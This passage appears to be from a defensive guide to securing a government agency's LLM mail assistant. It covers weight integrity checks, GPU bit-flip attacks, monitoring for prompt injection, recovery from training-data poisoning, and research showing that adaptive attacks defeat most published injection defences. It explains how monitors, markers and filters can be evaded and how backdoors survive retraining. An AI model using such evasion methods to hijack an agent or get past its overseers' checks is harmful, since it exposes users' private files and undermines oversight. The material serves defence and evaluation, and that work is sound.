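SI-7(12) requires an integrity check before the software runs, so the check lengthens server startup. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which takes 70 seconds to hash at 2 GB per second. If the agency restarts the server once a day and makes one further check, hashing takes less than two and a half minutes a day.

Hashing time matters more to a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises. The company can reduce it by hashing several weight files at once. Eight processor cores, each hashing 2 GB per second, would finish in about nine seconds, but only if the disks could supply 16 GB per second.

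If the software hashes a model file, closes it and then reopens it to load the model, an intruder can replace the file in between. The software should instead compute the digest from the same bytes that it sends to the GPU, and start the model only if the digest matches.

A hash tree lets the software check each piece as it arrives. The engineers divide the 140 GB into 140,000 blocks of 1 MB and compute a digest for each block. They then combine the digests in pairs:

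parent = H(left digest, right digest).

They repeat this until one digest remains, and sign it. To check a block, the software needs at most 18 other digests from the tree, because 2¹⁸ is more than 140,000. It can reject an altered block without reading the rest of the model.

All these checks depend on the software that performs them. An intruder with full control of the server can replace that software with a program that approves every file.

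### Hardware attestation

Attestation moves part of the check into hardware. As the server starts, each component computes the digest of the next one before running it. A security chip combines the digests into a running value, m:

new m = H(old m, digest of the next component).

This calculation is impractical to reverse, so a malicious component that has started can't restore m to the value it would have had otherwise. Using a key that never leaves the hardware, the chip signs m together with a random number from the computer that requested the report. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The requesting computer then compares m with the value it expects from an approved server.

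This process supports SI-7(9), which requires the organisation to verify the integrity of the startup process on the components it lists. SI-7(10) protects the startup firmware, for example by verifying updates and preventing unauthorised programs from changing it.

Attestation covers the model only if the software also adds the digest of the model's manifest to m. The agency can make the check harder to bypass by encrypting the model stored on the server. A separate computer would release the decryption key only after receiving a correct report, so a server with altered startup software could not load the model.

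Legitimate maintenance can also change the measurements. NVIDIA warned of a repair to some of its Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair alters the measurements that attestation verifies and could cause failures with driver versions r550.0 to r550.90.12. NVIDIA said these failures were not a security vulnerability. The agency should still confirm any such repair with the supplier before accepting the new measurements, because staff who assume that every failure comes from a repair will also accept an attacker's changes.

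### Approving a new version

Fine-tuning, quantising or merging models produces a new digest. Merging combines the parameters of two models, θ₁ and θ₂, for example by computing αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for some α between 0 and 1.

Quantising stores the parameters with less precision to save memory. In a simple version, software replaces each parameter w with the whole number

q = round(w / s),

where s is a fixed step size, and the model uses s × q in place of w. If s is 0.01, a parameter of 0.1234 becomes 12, and the model uses 0.12. Storing each q in one byte instead of two cuts the 140 GB model to about 70 GB.

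The quantised model may behave almost the same as the original, but its digest is completely different, so neither the old approval nor the publisher's signature covers the new file. The agency is now the publisher of its own version and has to approve and sign it.

Its approval record should include the digests of the original model and the training manifest, the software versions and settings, and the names of the people who made and approved the change. OMS has an optional section for such details, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for custom fields was still to come. For now, the agency can keep these details in a separate signed record.

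Quantising can usually give exactly the same result each time with the same software and settings, so a second engineer can repeat it on another machine and compare digests, which would reveal tampering on the first machine. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run and so round them differently. The agency instead has to restrict access to the training server and have the training software sign the fine-tuned model as soon as it finishes.

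In the January 2026 outline of its predictive AI overlay, NIST only names the controls on approving changes (CM-3) and on who may make them (CM-5). It gives more guidance on impact analysis (CM-4), warning that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It also recommends vulnerability scans (RA-5) after significant changes to a model or its pipeline. The agency should likewise repeat its accuracy tests and backdoor scans on its language model before it signs any new version, including a quantised one.

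### Changes after loading

Parameters in memory can change after the model file has been verified. The server software may be able to attach a new adapter while the model is running, so the agency should switch that feature off or apply the same signature check to each adapter. Hardware faults can also change parameters without any program writing to them.

In a Rowhammer attack, one program flips bits in memory that belongs to another. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU for the first time. They produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and used some of them against five image classifiers. In the worst of 50 attempts on each model, a single flip cut the classifiers' average accuracy from about 71% to 0.08%, no better than random guessing among their 1,000 classes.

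The damage depends on which bit changes. The classifiers stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, with some bits setting the scale (the exponent) and others the finer digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary parameter by 2¹⁶, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tested hit this bit. The other two hit finer digits and had almost no effect. They found no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080.

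A collapse like this would put the assistant out of service, but employees would notice it quickly. A subtler change would be more dangerous. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and colleagues, reports removing language models' safeguards with at most 25 chosen bit flips. GPUHammer's accuracy experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show whether an attacker could remove a language model's safeguards this way on a real GPU.

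Later attacks went beyond the model. *GPUBreach* (2026) used memory faults on NVIDIA GPUs to leak data, alter code and take control of the host computer. An attacker who controls the host could rewrite the parameters and disable the software that checks them.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with error correction switched off. This was at least 500 times as many as GPUHammer or GPUBreach had produced on any card, though the best earlier attack, GDDRHammer, came closer. Among the cards they tested, the researchers found no bit flips on newer ones with GDDR6 memory, or on any with GDDR6X or HBM, which NVIDIA uses in data-centre GPUs.

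All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. The agency uses its GPUs only for the assistant, so an attacker would first have to get code onto its server, perhaps in a malicious software library. Customers who share a GPU in the cloud are more exposed. GPUHammer notes that giving each customer a whole GPU in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, or dividing the GPU's memory in hardware, would block its attack on another customer's data.

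### Error-correcting memory and checksums

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind allows only combinations of data and check bits that differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the result is closest to the original, so the hardware can restore it. If two flip, the result may be equally close to several valid combinations, so the hardware detects the error but can't correct it. If three flip, the result may be one bit away from a different valid combination, so the hardware "corrects" the data to the wrong value.

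ECC was an effective defence against the GPUHammer attack, which caused only single-bit flips. It is off by default on the A6000 and similar cards because it uses memory and reduces performance. It takes up about 6% of the memory, or roughly 3 GB on a 48 GB card. On the A6000, the GPUHammer paper measured a loss of up to 12% in memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. The agency can easily accept these losses for an assistant that answers e-mail.

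GPUThor showed that ECC alone is not enough. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, it caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also took control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this worked on all four cards with ECC enabled. But Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three gave them no way to turn it on.

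OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, passed on NVIDIA's updated advice to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU (hardware that limits which host memory a GPU can reach) and using data-centre GPUs where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The IOMMU isn't a complete defence either, since GPUThor bypassed it using an error that ECC had miscorrected.

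Software can also check the parameters while the model runs. NIST includes protection of the running environment from tampering in its discussion of SI-7(17), so the agency could list such a check under that enhancement. One method uses the fact that a model spends most of its time multiplying matrices of parameters by vectors. Suppose it computes y = Wx, where W is a matrix with n rows. Before the model starts, software adds up each column of W:

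cⱼ = W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ.

Whenever the model computes y, the software checks that

y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The two sides should agree apart from small rounding errors. If a fault changes Wᵢⱼ by Δ, they differ by Δxⱼ. Suppose xⱼ is 0.5. A bit flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311 creates a difference of about 655, which the software will easily detect, but a flip that changes 0.02 by 5% creates a difference of only 0.0005, which rounding errors could hide.

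Storing c takes one extra row per matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows, that adds about 0.01% to its memory and multiplications. The slowdown would be somewhat larger, because the software also has to add up y and compare the results.

An exact checksum can catch the small changes too. The software treats the stored bits as whole numbers, adds them up and compares the total with the one it calculated when it loaded the model. This involves no rounding, so a single flipped bit always changes the total. Each check has the GPU read every parameter, which takes about as much memory traffic as generating one token in a typical model, so checking every minute would add little work. An attacker could choose flips that cancel out in the total, but the software can make this much harder by multiplying each number by a secret random factor before adding.

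These checksums will not stop an intruder who controls the whole server and can change the reference values as well. The agency can also reload the model from its verified file every night to remove any faults that have built up in memory.

### Checking a model on someone else's servers

An organisation that uses a hosted model can't compute the digest of the model's parameters, because it sees only the model's answers. The provider could replace the model, quantise it or attach an adapter without telling anyone. Attestation could help if the provider's hardware reported the digest of the model it had loaded, but the customer would still need a trusted reference digest to compare it with.

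The customer can instead test whether the answers come from the same probability distribution as those of a reference model. If the provider claims to run an open-weight model, the customer can rent a GPU for a day and run a verified copy. The customer then sends each prompt many times to both the provider's model and the copy, using the same system prompt and settings for choosing tokens. Individual answers will differ because the software picks tokens at random, so the test has to compare the two sets of answers as a whole.

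One way is to define the similarity of two answers, k(a, b), as the share of their first 50 characters that match, position by position. If x stands for the provider's answers to a prompt and y for the reference model's, the customer computes

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x′ and y′ are other answers from the same set. D should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. If answers within each set match in 40% of positions on average, but answers from different sets match in only 35%, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1.

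To test whether chance could explain that difference, software pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and computes D again. If only four of 999 random divisions give a D of at least 0.1, the p-value is (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.5%, which is strong evidence that the two models differ. A customer who repeats the test every day should require a low p-value, because a threshold of 5% would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days.

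Small differences take many queries to detect. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the hosted model 60%. The customer needs about 350 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the hosted model answers "yes" 69% of the time, the customer needs about 33,000 from each. Some providers report the probability of each token, which can reduce the number of queries considerably.

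When a provider keeps a model's parameters secret, the customer has no copy of them to compare against. The customer can instead save a large set of the model's answers when approving it and compare later answers with them. This can detect a change but can't show which model the provider was running originally. The customer should also require the provider to announce updates, because otherwise it can't tell an authorised update from tampering.

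A positive result doesn't prove an attack, since quantising the model or adding a hidden system prompt can also change its answers. A dishonest provider could avoid detection by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Like accuracy tests, these comparisons will usually miss a backdoor.

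## Monitoring a running system and responding to violations

An injected e-mail can hijack the agency's assistant without changing its parameters, so a matching digest doesn't mean the assistant is behaving safely. SI-4 also requires the agency to monitor the running system for attacks. Monitoring can reveal attacks that screening and load-time checks missed, but often only after the harm has begun, so the agency needs a response plan too.

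### What to detect and what to log

The SI-4(2) guidance in NIST's January 2026 outline covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model, but not prompt injection, so the agency has to add that to its own monitoring objectives. NIST also expects alerts to reach the appropriate staff, based on priorities and thresholds the organisation sets. The outline's SC-5(3) guidance, on denial of service, treats activity outside known performance limits as a possible attack. A similar rule would catch an injection that makes the assistant loop on a slow task.

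To detect these attacks and trace them afterwards, the agency needs a record of each e-mail the assistant handles.

| What to log | What it helps investigators find |
|---|---|
| The source and digest of each input | Other messages from the same attacker |
| Each retrieved passage, with its file and version | A malicious file in the document store |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and the e-mail and employee behind it | What the attacker reached |
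| Each output, including unsent drafts | Who received false information |
| The model's digest, including any adapter | Which replies came from an altered or poisoned model |
| The configuration version, covering the system prompt, chat template and tool rules | Changes outside the parameters |

Under SP 800-53 design principle SA-8(22), a system should record the relevant sequence of actions, identify the person or component behind each one, and protect the record from modification. The agency should therefore send its logs to a separate server where the assistant's credentials allow it to add entries but not change them.

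The logs will also contain private letters. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which publishes its own adaptation of the SI family, warns that automated monitoring can create unintended privacy risks. Instead of copying each letter into the logs, the agency can store a digest and a pointer to the original there, provided it keeps the original for as long as investigators might need it.

### Unusual sequences of tool calls

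Monitoring software can learn what the assistant normally does and flag departures from it. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, beginning with the riskiest agents. They also warn that analytics designed for human users do not carry over to agents. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents will be running during data collection. The software could also learn to treat an attack in that period as normal.

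A simple baseline records how often one action follows another. If a₁, …, aₙ are the assistant's actions on one e-mail, and p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) is how often aₜ came straight after aₜ₋₁ in the baseline, the software can compute a surprise score:

S = −[log₁₀ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₁₀ p(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)].

Suppose the assistant opens the sender's file after 90% of searches, then writes a draft 97% of the time, and sends 95% of its drafts. That sequence scores 0.08. The injected permit e-mail makes the assistant open another applicant's file, which normally happens one time in 1,000, and send it to an address outside the case record, which happens one time in 500, so this sequence scores 5.7.

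The software must record whose file and whose address each call involves. If it logged only tool names, the attack would look like ordinary searching, opening and sending. Even with these details recorded, a threshold of 3 would flag about ten harmless e-mails a day out of 10,000, such as those about disputes between neighbours that require opening both files. It would also miss an injection that falsifies a summary or a payment instruction, because the sequence of calls would be normal.

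Monitoring also has to be fast, because an agent can send a file in well under a second, and an alert that arrives a minute later can't prevent the leak. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. To prevent leaks, the agency can compute the score before each "send" call or hold all outgoing mail for five minutes, a delay no applicant would notice.

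### Marker data

The agency can also plant data that should never leave the system, such as an invented case file containing a random 16-character code. If the code appears in an outgoing message, the system has released data it should have kept. False alarms should be rare, because such a code will almost never occur by chance. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3, 2025) lists deception technology among the things to monitor, and recommends checking it after an incident for information about the attacker's behaviour.

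Invented files are much better at revealing bulk theft than targeted theft. If the agency hides 100 of them among 100,000 case files, an attacker who takes one file at random has a 0.1% chance of taking an invented one. An attacker who takes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.999^3,000). An attacker who wants only Mr Brown's file will not take any invented files.

To protect individual files, the agency could put a different code in each and block any message containing a code from a file its recipient isn't entitled to see. But the model may leave the code out when it summarises the file, and an attacker can use an injection to make it translate or encode the text. A code in the system prompt has the same weakness. Marker data can therefore reveal a leak, but their absence from outgoing mail doesn't rule one out.

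### Repeated test prompts

Operators can also run a fixed set of test prompts against the live model, which might include ordinary letters, requests that the assistant should refuse and e-mails with known injections. Any tool calls go to harmless copies of the real tools. If the assistant passed every test yesterday and fails several today, someone may have altered its parameters in memory, attached an adapter or changed its chat template. The tests should measure what the assistant does, such as which recipient it chooses, because its wording can vary from run to run.

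These tests are good at detecting widespread changes. If tampering makes the model fail on 1% of inputs like those in the set, 300 prompts have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But running 300 prompts every hour would add 7,200 requests a day to the agency's 10,000 e-mails. The agency could instead run the full set once a day and 20 of the prompts every hour. Twenty prompts give the same chance of detection only if the change affects at least about 14% of inputs.

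A run without failures also limits how often the model can be failing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 tests without a failure, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 e-mails a day, that allows up to about 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

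The tests must be independent for this to work. Running the same 300 prompts on ten days does not give 3,000 independent tests, because a model that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again. The agency should use its fixed set to detect changes and draw a fresh random sample of its mail to estimate the failure rate.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. A random sample of 300 e-mails will almost never contain a rare trigger, so a backdoored model will almost certainly pass. The conclusion that it fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary e-mails will be correct, but an attacker can deliberately send an e-mail containing the trigger at any time.

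### How well monitoring performs

Measurements of these methods are scarce. Help Net Security's summary gives no detection rate for behavioural baselines, NIST's outline sets no target, and there seem to be no public figures from 2025 or 2026 for marker data or repeated prompts on a live assistant. Activation probes scored well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, but researchers had built those models for the experiment. The EchoLeak flaw took about five months to repair after its discovery, but outside researchers found it, so the delay is not evidence of how quickly monitoring detects an attack.

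SI-3(6) requires an organisation to test its malware protection by introducing harmless code, then verify that the system detects and reports it. The agency could do the same by sending itself a weekly e-mail that tries to extract a marker file, and recording whether an alert reached the person on duty and how long it took. Staff should vary these e-mails, or the agency will measure only how well it detects one familiar attack.

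### Stopping the damage

SI-15, the control on output filtering, requires an organisation to check that output from the programs it lists is consistent with the expected content, according to Cloudaware's *SI-15 Information Output Filtering*. NIST's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, gives SQL injection as an example of an attack that produces unexpected output. The filter should detect the extraneous content, prevent its display and alert the monitoring tools.

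For the mail assistant, the filter can block a reply that contains a marker, an account number missing from the trusted table or a link to a site that isn't the agency's. It can also convert replies to plain text and remove every web address that isn't approved, which reduces the opportunity for formatting tricks like the one that got past Copilot's link filter. The filter cannot verify whether an ordinary sentence about a permit is true.

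Cloudaware's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* says that SI-17 requires an organisation to list failure conditions and the fail-safe procedure for each. Tenable's *FAIL-SAFE PROCEDURES*, a copy of an older version, gives loss of communication between critical components as an example of a failure. Possible responses include alerting an operator, restarting the system or shutting processes down. The agency's list should include failures of its own defences. If the log server or the tool-call gateway stops responding, the assistant should stop sending mail. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the monitoring and then act unobserved.

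Once an alert looks serious, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend four kinds of containment at once:

- revoking credentials and suspending sessions
- blocking outgoing traffic
- disabling tools and freezing the system's state
- restricting access to data and increasing logging

They also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. An attacker could trip the breaker to stop the service. The agency can limit the harm by having the breaker disable the assistant's search and send tools, so that it can only draft, and by shutting the assistant down fully only if the parameters or tool code have changed. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, similarly suggests reducing a model's access to data, tools and networks.

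Staff should copy the assistant's context and, if they suspect tampering, its parameters in memory before they restart anything, because a restart destroys both. SP 800-61r3 advises consulting the legal department before leaving an attacker active in an isolated copy of the system to watch them, and warns that the delay can let the attacker extend their access.

### Recovering from a prompt injection

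An injection usually changes nothing that SI-7 protects, so it will not trigger the automatic response under SI-7(5). The alert has to come from SI-4 or SI-15. Restarting the server clears the current context, but the malicious e-mail stays in the inbox, and the assistant will follow its instructions again if it rereads the message.

The response team should quarantine the e-mail and use the logs to find every run that read it. It should then look for similar messages and for anything the assistant wrote while hijacked, including summaries in the document store and replies awaiting approval as training records. NIST recommends checking other potential targets, since an incident can otherwise continue unnoticed. If a case file has left the agency, revoking credentials won't recover it, and the agency may have a legal duty to notify the people concerned.

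The parameters need no repair unless the assistant's output has already entered a training run.

### Recovering from parameter tampering

A parameter digest that doesn't match triggers the shutdown the agency chose under SI-7(5) and opens an incident under SI-7(7). The team then restores the last verified parameters from a backup that cannot be accessed with the assistant's credentials.

SP 800-61r3 calls for staff to examine the backup for signs of compromise before using it, and to fix the root cause and examine the restored system before putting it back into service. If an intruder altered the model file through a flaw in the server software, restoring the file without fixing the flaw would let the intruder alter it again. If the intruder could have used the signing key, the agency also needs a new key and has to determine which signed files are genuine without relying on their signatures.

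The team must also decide which replies to review. With one digest check a day, an altered file could have been in use for up to 24 hours, in which time the system handles about 10,000 e-mails. The digest in each log entry narrows that period only if the software recomputes it. If the software copies the value from startup, the entries will keep showing the approved digest after someone changes the parameters in memory.

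### Recovering from poisoned training data

A signed copy protects only against changes made after signing, so it does not help if the model was poisoned before then. Suppose that in September the agency has four signed models and traces some strange "send" calls to 60 letters from one correspondent.

| Model | Trained from | Poisoned letters in that training run | Signature | Safe to restore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
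| Downloaded model | – | None known | Valid | Yes, unless it arrived with a backdoor |
| January version | Downloaded model | 0 | Valid | Yes, on the same condition |
| April version | January version | 60 | Valid | No |
| July version, now in use | April version | 0 | Valid | No |

Restoring the July version from its backup would bring back the same backdoor. Its own training manifest is clean, but it inherited the backdoor because its training started from the April version's parameters. Removing the 60 letters from the archive and training the July version further would not reliably remove the backdoor, because backdoors often survive training on clean data.

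To find a safe version, let D(v) be the records used to train version v and P the set of suspect records. Version v is a candidate only if

D(v) ∩ P is empty, and the version it started from is also a candidate.

The agency should go back to the January version, the newest candidate, and retrain it on the later records without the poisoned ones. It could avoid much of this trouble by starting every fine-tuning run from the downloaded model. Removing a record would then take one new run, and no intermediate version could pass on a backdoor.

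Deciding what belongs in P is the difficult part, because the 60 letters are only the ones the agency found. The agency should add other letters from the same sender, near copies and any record containing the suspected trigger. If any of these went into the January version, the agency has to return to the downloaded model. If the downloaded model is itself poisoned, the agency has no safe version and must replace the model, since it cannot repeat the publisher's pre-training.

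NIST says in its draft profile that recovery can range from restoring data to completely retraining a model. It recommends recording the dataset version, training date and settings for each model, and the agency needs these records to apply the rule above. NIST also recommends testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning. These tests are unreliable when nobody knows the trigger, but the agency may now be able to work it out from the poisoned letters.

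That makes the rule of three much more useful. If the agency puts the trigger into 300 varied e-mails and the retrained model handles them all correctly, it can conclude that this trigger works less than about 1% of the time on such e-mails. It should run the same test on the July version, which ought to fail. If the July version also passes, the agency has probably not found the real trigger and should keep the assistant in drafting-only mode while it investigates.

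## How the defences are tested

Sending a known trigger to a retrained model 300 times tests one repair against one attack. The agency also needs to know whether all its controls are in place, and whether they would stop an attacker who has studied them. These questions need different tests, because a system can have all its controls in place and still fail to stop such an attacker.

### Assessing whether a control is in place

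SP 800-53A, the companion to the control catalogue, gives a procedure for assessing each control. NIST (2022) says the current revision can be used to verify that an organisation has implemented its controls and that they achieve the desired outcomes. Each procedure breaks a control, including whatever the organisation wrote in its blanks, into short statements, and the assessor decides whether each one is true. For SI-10, the main statement is that the organisation checks the validity of the inputs it listed.

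Assessors examine documents, settings and records, interview the people responsible for the safeguard, and test it by operating it. For the mail assistant, they might do the following.

| Method | SI-10 | SI-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | The list of inputs; the detector's settings; a sample of its logs | The list of protected files; the signed manifest; records of past checks |
| Interview | The engineers who chose the threshold; the staff who release held messages | The person who holds the signing key; the security team on duty |
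| Test | Send a forbidden attachment type, invisible characters and a few known injections | Change a protected file on a test server and wait for the alert |

Assessments vary in thoroughness. An assessor might read one day's logs or a year's, and send one test e-mail or a thousand. In SP 800-171A, a related guide for contractors' systems, NIST lets the customer decide the depth and coverage of an assessment.

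Suppose the assessor sends ten e-mails with well-known injections, and the detector flags all ten. The settings match the agency's entry, the logs contain a score for every e-mail that month, and the engineers can explain their threshold. The agency passes SI-10 because it checks the inputs it listed. But an attacker may need only an afternoon to find a wording that the detector misses, and the assessor's tests would not reveal this. The agency could likewise pass SI-7 because every digest matches, even if the model already had a backdoor when it arrived.

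In its 2021 announcement *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls*, NIST rejected checklists and simple pass-or-fail results, and called for evidence that controls operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The evidence needed therefore depends largely on which outcome the agency being assessed writes down. An assessor can confirm from the logs that "software scores every e-mail", but confirming that "no outsider can obtain another person's file by e-mail" requires someone to try to obtain a file that way.

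*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a similar standard for penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Testers traditionally succeed by gaining access to something, such as a server or a database. The paper would also count making the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose as success. In its example, an attacker plants text without breaking into anything. An assistant that ranks security alerts reads the text and downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst sees it.

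Testers count an error as a successful attack only if they can show a feasible way for an attacker to cause it, under stated assumptions about what the attacker can do. For example, an attack succeeds if an injected sentence makes an agency's mail assistant report that an applicant has withdrawn an objection. The same mistake without an injection would be an accuracy problem.

### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied Kodathala's banking tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal in one of four simulated settings: an office with e-mail and files, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack.

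*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks an agent to summarise unread e-mails and forward the summary to a team leader. The attacker wants the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The benchmark places the injected text where untrusted data would normally appear, such as in the body of an e-mail. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated system to see whether the agent sent the summary and whether it sent the calendar.

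A tester can calculate three rates from the results:

- the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share that it completes when there is one
- the attack success rate

The first two rates measure usefulness. Without them, an agent that refused to read e-mail would appear to be the best defended, because its attack success rate would be zero. Comparing the first rate with and without a defence shows how much ordinary work the defence prevents.

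An attack can also fail because the agent is not capable of achieving the attacker's goal. AgentDojo therefore includes a run in which the user directly asks for that goal. If the agent achieves only half the goals when the user asks for them, an attack success rate of 20% is 40% of the achievable maximum. A more capable model might have a higher attack success rate simply because it can complete more of the attacker's goals.

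Programmed checks give the same result every time, and an attacker can't use persuasive text to change it. They work best for detecting actions, such as sending a file. Code that detects misleading summaries is much harder to write, so the agency would need people to read a sample of the summaries its assistant writes under attack.

The benchmark's developers acknowledged in 2024 that their attacks and defences were relatively simple. They suggested adding stronger ones and limiting the length and format of the injected text to match what a realistic attacker could do. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), adds longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. The helpful instructions matter for the agency because its letters are full of legitimate requests. A defence that makes the model ignore every instruction in an e-mail could do well on a test where all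 third-party instructions are malicious, but fail to handle legitimate requests.

### NIST's hijacking experiments

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to study how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

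CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model. They designed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. This matters because an attack can work on the tasks used to design it and fail on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the system.

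The model is now two years old, so 81% is not an estimate for current models. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters because the model and the type of task were the same, and only the effort put into the attack had changed. Someone who saw only the 11% would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also fixed errors in the benchmark and added more damaging goals: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing files in bulk and sending personalised phishing e-mails. The agent often complied with these too. NIST has published the extended version as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

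An average success rate across different attack goals can hide the most important result. CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five goals, one of which was to send a harmless e-mail and another to steal the user's largest files and demand a ransom. They achieved some goals far more often than others. The agency should report the rate for disclosing a case file separately, because the average could fall only because attacks with harmless goals succeed less often.

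About a year later, CAISI helped analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model.

That alone is a low bar, since each model faced an average of roughly 19,000 attempts and one success is enough. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. The agency's tests of its own assistant should therefore include attacks that succeeded against more resistant models.

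### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

CAISI attacked models, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Developers had usually tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that took no account of the defence.

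The researchers instead assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Their software proposed an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding and used the result to improve the next one. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scoring.

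Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, at least in part.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only one field | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on preferred and rejected replies | 96% |
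| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a known-answer test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Attacks on the other two defences, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

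These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's test procedure. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to find and send a file. For Meta SecAlign, the attacker had to achieve a goal in AgentDojo.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A test that uses only automated attacks can therefore overstate a defence's strength.

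A developer of one of these defences could fairly object that the researchers tested it against too strong an attacker. When they attacked the classifiers, their software received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger writing to the agency could not see. They also set no tight limit on computing power. A defence that lengthens an attack from an afternoon to a month would fail their test but might still deter many attackers.

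This objection has some force for a detector that an organisation keeps secret, but much less for one that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy and read its scores. MELON also failed most of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful in practice because they stop unsophisticated attacks, and object mainly to stronger claims.

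None of the 12 defences fixes the plan in advance or checks permissions outside the model, as CaMeL and the tool-call gateways do, so the results don't show how well those designs would resist the same attacks. Five of the researchers also helped to develop CaMeL, so they have a stake in the comparison. Rewording an e-mail can't make ordinary code skip a check, so an adaptive tester of such a design would look for permitted actions that cause harm, mistakes in the policy or its checks, and routes around the gateway.

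Nasr and colleagues also warn against using another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because an attack can fool that model too. They point out that no experiment can prove a defence secure. Testers can only try to break it, and if they fail, the result is stronger evidence of security the harder they tried.

### One attempt and many

Most benchmarks try each attack once, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

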